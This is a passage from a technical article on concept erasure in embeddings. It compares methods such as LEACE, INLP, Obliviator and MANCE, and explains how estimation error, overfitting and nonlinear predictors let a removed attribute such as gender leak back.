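Jin and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data where the right answer is known. Each example has 1,024 independent, normally distributed features, and the attribute is whether the first one is positive, so deleting that feature removes the attribute completely. Instead of deleting it, they estimated the difference in means from a sample and projected it out. They then trained a logistic regression on 2,000 other examples to predict the attribute and tested it on 2,000 more.

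The last column below shows what an attacker who knew the remaining direction could achieve, calculated from this data with the formula SN/(S + N).

| Examples used to fit the map | AUROC of the trained attacker | AUROC with the direction known (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 | 0.75 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 | 0.69 |

When Jin and colleagues deleted the first feature itself, the attacker's AUROC was 0.499. The features here encode the attribute in only that one direction, so the AUROC of 0.88 that remains after removing an estimated direction is due to estimation error. Without this check, someone could mistake the 0.88 for evidence that the features encode the attribute in many directions.

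The results were similar when Jin and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about hand contact from the 1,024 features of V-JEPA2. For photographs, a newly trained attacker's AUROC was 0.876 when they fitted the map to 100 examples and 0.647 when they fitted it to 6,000. For video frames, it was 0.927 with 100 examples and 0.626 with 4,000. According to the formula, an attacker who knew the remaining direction could reach about 0.72 for photographs and 0.76 for video frames at the larger sample sizes, so estimation error alone could account for the information that remained.

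### When there are too many features for the examples

The covariance matrix Σxx is also estimated from a sample. A sample of n examples varies in at most n − 1 directions. If there are n or more features, the estimated Σxx has no inverse, and ordinary whitening would divide by zero.

The pseudoinverse in the *LEACE* formula avoids this by whitening only the directions in which the sample varies. The mapped features still have exactly zero covariance with z in the fitting data, because the sample is constant in the other directions. But new examples vary in those directions too, and the map leaves that variation unchanged.

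Another problem is overfitting. With this many features, a linear model can usually predict z perfectly in the sample. The prediction ẑ then equals z, so LEACE changes the fitting examples exactly as Oracle LEACE would. For new people, ẑ is less accurate, so LEACE changes their features by the wrong amounts.

Ridge regularization adds a small constant to every diagonal entry of Σxx, which makes the matrix invertible and prevents division by tiny variances. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of Σxx and a matrix that gives every direction the same variance. Formulas such as Ledoit–Wolf and OAS (Oracle Approximating Shrinkage) calculate the weight from the data, with more shrinkage for smaller samples. In *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, Belrose (2023) reported adding a Ledoit–Wolf formula to the LEACE software to cope with small samples.

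In the running example, the average variance is 2.5. Shrinking Σxx = diag(4, 1) by 20% gives diag(3.7, 1.3), and the LEACE formula then gives

P = [[0.42, −0.83], [−0.29, 0.58]].

This map still sends Σxz to zero. Its mean squared change is 2.57, slightly above the minimum of 2.5. Shrinking by 100% would give mean projection, with a change of 3.4. The increase from 2.5 to 2.57 is worth accepting if the estimate of Σxx is too noisy to find the true minimum.

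Adding a ridge term to Σxx or shrinking it does not reduce the leakage calculated above. For a binary attribute, the kernel of the LEACE projection is the line spanned by the estimated Σxz, whatever matrix is used for whitening. Linear models refitted without regularization therefore predict z equally well with or without ridge or shrinkage. Reducing this leakage requires more examples, fewer features or a better estimate of Σxz.

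The estimate of Σxx matters more when it affects which directions a method removes or keeps, as in the spectral method and INLP on whitened features. Jin and colleagues tested INLP on whitened features by removing one classifier's direction from the hand photographs. When they estimated the covariance matrix from 200 images, a new classifier still had a median AUROC of 0.838 over five random samples, compared with 0.639 when they used all 17,206 images. For the video frames, the AUROC was 0.844 with 500 examples and 0.722 with all 11,564.

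Standardising the features did not make whitening safe. In the photographs, the standardised features still varied about 91,000 times as much along one direction as along another. Jin and colleagues therefore raised the smallest variances to one ten-thousandth of the largest. Like shrinkage, such a floor makes the result depend somewhat on the coordinates again.

### The pattern that a map leaves in its own fitting data

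Fitting the map to the same examples one wants to share avoids the leakage on new data but creates another problem. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) showed that the edited examples tend to lie near examples of the opposite group.

The simplest case has one man at (4, 1) and one woman at (0, −1). Their difference is (4, 2), so mean projection removes the direction (2, 1). Both people have x1 − 2x2 = 2, so the projection maps them to the same point, and each person's nearest neighbour is now of the other gender.

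Johansson proved a more general result for mean projection. Suppose a classifier assigns each person in the edited data to the closer of the average man and the average woman, both computed from everyone else. The classifier is always wrong, except for a tie when the person lies exactly at the average of their own group.

Suppose an edited feature has the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for five men, and the average for both men and women is 0. Leaving out the man at 2 lowers the average of the other men to −0.5. He is now closer to the women's average, so the classifier classifies him as a woman. Leaving someone out moves their own group's average away from them but doesn't change the other group's average.

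In Johansson's tests of mean projection, the accuracy of the gender predictions was always zero. This is as informative as an accuracy of 100%, since an attacker who knows everyone else's gender only has to reverse the prediction.

Johansson then tested INLP on product reviews, half positive and half negative, with sentiment as the attribute. He represented the reviews by word counts or by BERT embeddings, ran INLP on all of them, and used cross-validation to see whether logistic regression could still predict the sentiment. For word counts, accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, far below the 50% expected from guessing. For BERT embeddings, it also fell below chance, but this took more rounds, especially with more reviews.

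More than half of the reviews had a nearest neighbour with the opposite sentiment. Johansson used this to recover the groups without labels through anti-clustering, which divides examples into groups whose members are as different from each other as possible. When there were many more features than examples, the two groups often matched the original sentiment perfectly. The method also worked on random features with random labels, where there had been nothing to remove, so INLP itself had added the label information to the data.

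Johansson did not explain why the number of features matters so much, but for mean projection the reason is simple. Suppose there are at least as many features as people, and no person's features are a linear combination of the others'. After the edit, only one weighted sum of the people's features equals zero, apart from multiples of it. It gives every man the weight 1/n₁ and every woman −1/n₀. Anyone can find these weights by solving linear equations, and their signs show who belongs to which group. With more people than features, many other weighted sums are also zero, which hides the grouping better.

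Some of the pattern remains in large samples. Because men and women have equal averages overall, any difference between them in one half of the data must be reversed in the other half. In the earlier example of 768 features and 5,000 people per group, an attacker who knows the gender of half of each group can compute a score from the difference in means among these people. On the others, this score has an AUROC of about 0.35, or 0.65 after reversing it. If the hospital had fitted the map to a separate sample of the same size, this attacker would reach only about 0.59.

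Measures that compare whole groups can miss this. Johansson calculated a standard distance between the distributions of positive and negative reviews. The distance fell steadily as INLP removed more directions, even while labels became easier to infer from individual reviews.

He and colleagues fitted LEACE to the radiograph embeddings being released, which also lowered a neural network attacker's AUROC within diagnoses from 0.771 to 0.740. But they trained the attacker on patients whose images had not been used to fit the map, so it could not have learned the reversed pattern. An attacker who knows the attribute for some of the released patients might do better.

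The pattern is harmless if the only aim is to train a model that doesn't rely on the attribute. Johansson recommends that anyone who wants to publish the data fit the map on some examples and publish only the others.

### Separate data for fitting, attacking and measuring

A sound test needs one set of examples to fit the map, a second to train the attacker and a third to measure the attacker's performance.

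Testing an attacker on new examples is not enough if it was trained on the fitting data. A logistic regression trained on that data gives every example the same score. Jin and colleagues point out that its AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5 even on new examples, however much those examples reveal about the sensitive attribute. Cross-validation within the fitting data can make the removal look even more successful because the attacker's accuracy can fall below chance, but this is a sign of the reversed pattern.

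Researchers who predict illness from brain scans arrived at a similar rule. Patients tend to move more in the scanner than healthy people, so a model may detect movement instead of disease. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* recommends estimating the effect of such a variable from the training data alone, then removing it from both the training and the test data. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compares this approach with a regression fitted to the whole dataset, for predicting sex from brain activity while controlling for age and brain size. Fitting on the training data alone gave performance estimates closer to the results on new data.

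The three sets must not share patients, or videos if the examples are frames. Otherwise, an attacker may recognise a person instead of detecting the attribute. When labelled examples are scarce, cross-fitting makes better use of them by repeating the test with different divisions of the data and averaging the results. The three roles must stay separate in each repetition.

Choosing between attackers requires a validation set, which should come from the attacker's share of the data. In the radiograph study, this set contained only one to nine images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to compare attackers within each diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore chose by overall AUROC, which sometimes favoured the weaker attacker. For the BiomedCLIP embeddings after LEACE, the chosen attackers had a conditional AUROC of 0.648, while the neural network alone had 0.731.

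Repeated use makes the third set less reliable, because researchers start to choose methods that happen to do well on it. Jin and colleagues disclosed that they had evaluated 1,865 configurations on the official test data for their hand images. They left those results out of their main tables and instead divided the official training data into three parts.

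## What nonlinear predictors recover after linear removal

Even with unlimited data, a linear eraser only makes the groups' average features equal. The groups can still differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear predictor can use these differences to recover the sensitive attribute.

Suppose a feature x is normally distributed with mean 0 for both men and women, but its standard deviation is 3 for men and 1 for women. x has zero covariance with gender, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. Yet most values far from zero belong to men. Guessing "man" when |x| is above 1.57 and "woman" otherwise is right for 60% of men and 88% of women. If the groups are the same size, the accuracy is 74%. Ranking people by |x| gives an AUROC of 0.80 for gender, while ranking them by x gives 0.5.

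The same can happen in the running example. After LEACE, both features are multiples of x1 − 2x2, which has the same average for men and women and a variance of 8. Because Σxx is computed over men and women together, the variance of x1 − 2x2 could still be 14.4 among men and 1.6 among women, which again makes the men's standard deviation three times the women's. If both distributions are normal, guessing "man" whenever x1 − 2x2 is above 2 or below −2 would be right 74% of the time.

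Even a linear model can find this pattern if someone adds x² as a feature. In the first example, x² averages 9 for men and 1 for women, and a linear regression of gender on x² has an R² of 0.16.

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, measured how much gender information remains in GloVe word vectors. They applied several erasers to words with a male or female bias, then trained new classifiers to predict which bias each word had:

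| Eraser | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Accuracy of a nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55% | 94% |
| R-LACE | 54% | 93% |
| Kernelized R-LACE | 60% | 96% |
| IGBP | 57% | 70% |

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) introduces kernelized R-LACE, which computes many nonlinear functions of the features and applies linear erasure to those. This can stop a particular nonlinear predictor from recovering the sensitive attribute, but the protection does not transfer to other kinds of predictor.

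IGBP, Iskander and colleagues' own method, trains a small neural network to predict the attribute, moves every vector towards the network's decision boundary, and repeats this with a new network. With a linear classifier instead of the network, IGBP is the same as INLP. It left much less information about the attribute than the other methods did, but 70% is still well above chance.

### When linear removal is complete

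Linear removal leaves nothing behind if the features of each group follow a normal distribution and both groups have the same covariance matrix S. Kleindessner and colleagues proved this for fair PCA, and their two-step proof works for any linear map with PΣxz = 0:

1. If the original means are m₁ for men and m₀ for women, the new features are normal with means Pm₁ and Pm₀, and both groups have the covariance matrix PSPᵀ.
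2. The condition PΣxz = 0 makes the two means equal. A normal distribution depends only on its mean and covariance matrix, so the groups now have identical distributions and no function can tell them apart.

A label correlated with the attribute can break the assumption. Suppose the features are normal within each of the four combinations of gender and profession, with one shared covariance matrix. Men's features are then a mixture of two normal distributions, 70% from surgeons and 30% from nurses, and women's are the reverse. After LEACE, the two mixtures have the same mean but are skewed in opposite directions.

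This effect would be slight in the running example. If the gender gap is the same in both professions, surgeons and nurses of the same gender differ by 2.9 on average on x1 − 2x2, and the standard deviation within each combination of profession and gender is 2.5. A nonlinear model can recover more about gender when the features separate the professions better. The extreme case is the score y − 0.4z, where everyone's gender can be read from which of the four values they have.

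### Predictions with two classes and with more

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied the case where outsiders see only a classifier's predictions, not the features, in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They assumed that someone erases gender from the features, fits a linear classifier for the label, and reveals the class it predicts for each person.

With two classes, a linear occupation classifier compares a linear score with a threshold. An attacker who sees only its output, "surgeon" or "nurse", can guess "man" for one and "woman" for the other, so the guess also comes from comparing a linear score with a threshold. If no such classifier can predict gender from the features, the attacker cannot predict it from the classifier's output either.

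A version of the result also holds when protection is imperfect. Suppose the groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 52% accuracy. Then any linear yes-or-no classifier selects men and women at rates that differ by at most four percentage points, no matter how unevenly the professions are divided between the genders.

This premise is stronger than PΣxz = 0 because it concerns accuracy, which is not a convex loss. In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the rule "x is above 1.57" selects 30% of men and 6% of women, and predicts gender with 62% accuracy. LEACE therefore does not guarantee the protection the theorem describes.

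With three or more classes, a linear classifier computes a linear score for each class and then picks the highest, which is a nonlinear step. Suppose the scores for three professions are x − 1.57, 0 and −x − 1.57. The classifier picks the second profession exactly when |x| is below 1.57, so its predictions reveal gender with 74% accuracy.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell gave an example in which gender remains fully recoverable. Four clusters of people lie in a plane, one in each quadrant, with men in two opposite quadrants and women in the other two. The clusters can be arranged so that both genders have the same average position and no linear model predicts gender better than a constant guess. A linear classifier with four classes can still identify each person's quadrant, and therefore their gender.

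After R-LACE erased gender from BERT embeddings of the biographies, ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked little about gender across 15 random pairs. Classifiers trained on four to eight classes that were constructed only to reveal gender recovered it almost perfectly. A multiclass linear model can therefore leak nearly all of the erased gender information, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary profession classifiers do.

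### Obliviator: the cost of nonlinear protection

Akbari and colleagues explain that kernelized methods fail because they remove the attribute z linearly from one set of nonlinear functions, and an attacker can apply further nonlinear functions to the result. Their method, Obliviator, aims to make the features independent of z. It measures dependence by summing squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the features and functions of z. With a rich enough family of functions, the sum is zero only if the features and z are independent.

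Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small neural network to transform the features so that they depend less on z but still depend on the original features, on the features from the previous round and, if available, on the label y.
2. Consider nonlinear functions of the network's output that have zero covariance with z. Keep those that covary most with the quantities to be preserved, and use them as the features for the next round.

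The second step is an eigenvalue problem much like the one in fair PCA. The label is optional, so Akbari and colleagues could measure how much including it helps.

They used the biographies and two sets of tweets. For the tweets, the attribute was the author's dialect, and the label was sentiment in one set and whether the tweet mentions another user in the other. After each round, they trained several nonlinear attackers and recorded the highest accuracy.

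Obliviator brought this accuracy down to about the majority rate on all three datasets. The best earlier methods left it 12 to 14 percentage points above that rate when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task and the erasers could use the label, and 8 to 12 points above with the original BERT features and no label.

Obliviator lost little accuracy on the two tweet tasks when it used the label, and more when it didn't. On the biographies, using the label helped most in the last rounds, when the remaining gender information was closely tied to profession.

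How much label information was lost in removing the attribute also depended on the language model that produced the features. The loss was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT, smaller for Llama, and smallest for DeepSeek when Obliviator used the label. Akbari and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between removing the attribute and keeping label information reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily inherent in the world.

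This can be true of only part of the loss, because predictions that are independent of gender still have a minimum error when the label's base rate differs by gender.

The same limit applies to another of their results. They found a worse trade-off when they skewed the tweets so that, for example, 80% of the happy ones were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. They attribute this to biased estimates of dependence. But if there are equally many happy and sad tweets, 80% of the African American English tweets are happy, compared with 20% of the Standard American English ones. Any predictor independent of dialect must then get at least 30% of such tweets wrong, even with perfect estimates.

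### MANCE: small steps that stay near real examples

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to remove nonlinear information without damaging other, unlabelled information. They assume that real feature vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that edits along this surface do less damage than edits in other directions.

The method trains a neural network to predict the sensitive attribute z, then finds the direction in which moving each person's features would change the network's prediction most. It keeps only the part of that direction along which the person's nearest neighbours in the original data also vary, and moves the features along it by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. It repeats these moves for 60 rounds, training a new network every eight rounds.

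Two variants begin with linear steps. MANCE+ applies LEACE first. MANCE++ applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most, which are eigenvectors of the difference between their covariance matrices. This second step targets the pattern in the example with standard deviations of 3 and 1, but in the running example it would delete x1 − 2x2 and all the information about profession. The features in the experiments had between 768 and 5,376 dimensions, so losing three of them matters much less.

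The method does not use the label y to compute the edits. Avitan and colleagues used y only to choose the stopping round and to score the result.

Of the 119 tests, 39 involved removing sycophancy, gender or safety from the features of 13 language models while trying to preserve the preferred answer, profession or helpfulness, respectively. The other 80 used photographs of celebrities. Each of 40 facial attributes was removed in two tests, one meant to preserve the five attributes most correlated with it and the other the five least correlated.

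The table shows the language-model tests in which label accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points. Leakage is the accuracy of a new neural network at predicting z, minus the majority rate.

| Eraser | Tests within the limit | Average leakage (points) | Tests with leakage of at most 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 | 18.6 | 5 |
| LEACE and variance step | 38 | 8.9 | 16 |
| INLP | 39 | 13.8 | 7 |
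| IGBP | 38 | 9.4 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 39 | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE | 39 | 2.0 | 20 |
| MANCE+ | 39 | 1.0 | 25 |
| MANCE++ | 37 | 0.0 | 32 |

Deleting two directions after LEACE halved the leakage, so unequal variances seem to account for much of what the neural network found. After the linear steps, the network detected no leakage for sycophancy, 14.8 points for gender and 11.5 points for safety.

To test their assumption about the surface, Avitan and colleagues also ran MANCE++ without restricting the direction of the edits. In the language-model tests, this version left six to ten points of leakage and often exceeded the limit on label damage.

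On the photographs, preserving closely related attributes was harder. With the most correlated attributes, MANCE++ stayed within the same three-point limit for 34 of 40 attributes, and Obliviator did so for 15. LEACE, INLP and IGBP stayed within the limit for most attributes but left four to seven points of leakage.

These figures probably understate leakage in practice. Avitan and colleagues used the test data to choose each iterative method's best round, which favours those methods over LEACE because LEACE produces only one result. The attacking network was small, with a quarter as many hidden units as the network that guided the edits. It was evidently also trained on the examples used to fit the eraser, so it may miss information that remains in new examples. Many facial attributes are rare, so accuracy equal to the majority rate is weak evidence that no information remains.

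The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists Obliviator as within the three-point limit in 13 language-model tests rather than 39, with no leakage in those 13.

MANCE is also slower than LEACE. In one test, fitting and applying MANCE took about eight minutes, compared with four seconds for LEACE. Applying MANCE to a new example also requires searching the original data for that example's neighbours.

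### How much information perfect removal must cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) derives a limit that applies to any eraser, linear or not. The entropy H(x) is the average information in a person's features, measured in bits, and H(x|z) is the uncertainty about those features that remains once z is known.

If an eraser computes new features x′ from x alone, and x′ is independent of z, then x′ contains at most H(x|z) bits about x. This is because the information x′ contains about x is the sum of its information about z, which is zero, and its information about x given z, which cannot exceed H(x|z). So if x determines a balanced binary attribute z, removing z perfectly loses at least one bit of the information in x.

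An eraser can reach the limit in a small example. Suppose x has four equally likely values, two that occur only among men and two that occur only among women. The eraser produces x′ by sending one male and one female value to A and the other two to B. While x contains two bits of information, x′ contains one bit and no information about gender.

This works because the men's and women's values have the same probabilities, so they can be paired off. If the men's values are split 50:50 and the women's 90:10, no such pairing exists. The eraser can randomise some of the women's values to make them 50:50 too, but x′ then keeps only 0.55 bits about x, below the limit of 0.73.

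Keeping more than H(x|z) bits is possible only by leaking. Each extra bit about x reveals at least one bit about z.

The limit is on information about x in general, which can differ greatly from information about the label. In the example with four values, let each gender have one value for surgeons and one for nurses. If the eraser pairs male surgeons with female nurses, x′ still contains the full bit allowed, but nobody can use it to predict profession without knowing the person's gender. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do not use the label, so their theory gives no reason to prefer pairing male surgeons with female surgeons, which would preserve profession.

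Their proof also assumes that x has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs in both groups. On artificial data that met these assumptions, their eraser reached the limit when the groups' probabilities could be matched one to one. INLP and LEACE kept more information about x but leaked the attribute. For real embeddings, they had to estimate the feature distribution from a sample, which is hard in thousands of dimensions. They still measured less leakage with their eraser than with the other methods when removing religion from embeddings of online comments.

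### Who will use the features

Whether linear removal is enough depends on which model uses the features. Belrose and colleagues argued in *LEACE* that a model cannot use an attribute that no predictor in a given family can recover, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model.

An employer who fits a linear scoring model and controls how it is used meets this condition, but still has to check the selection rates after applying a threshold or picking the highest of 28 profession scores. None of the nonlinear methods tested on real embeddings has a proven guarantee comparable to LEACE's.

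It is less clear whether linear erasure is enough when editing features inside a neural network, because the later layers are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues suggest that it may often be enough, since networks seem to encode many features along linear directions. The sycophancy results in *MANCE* support this, but the gender and safety results do not.

A hospital that publishes embeddings cannot choose who uses them, so He et al. included neural networks among their attackers. These networks could still detect chest tubes after LEACE. LEACE's guarantee against linear predictors is weak protection here because anyone can train a small neural network. Nonlinear erasers can reduce the leakage much further, but a near-chance test result applies only to the attackers tested.
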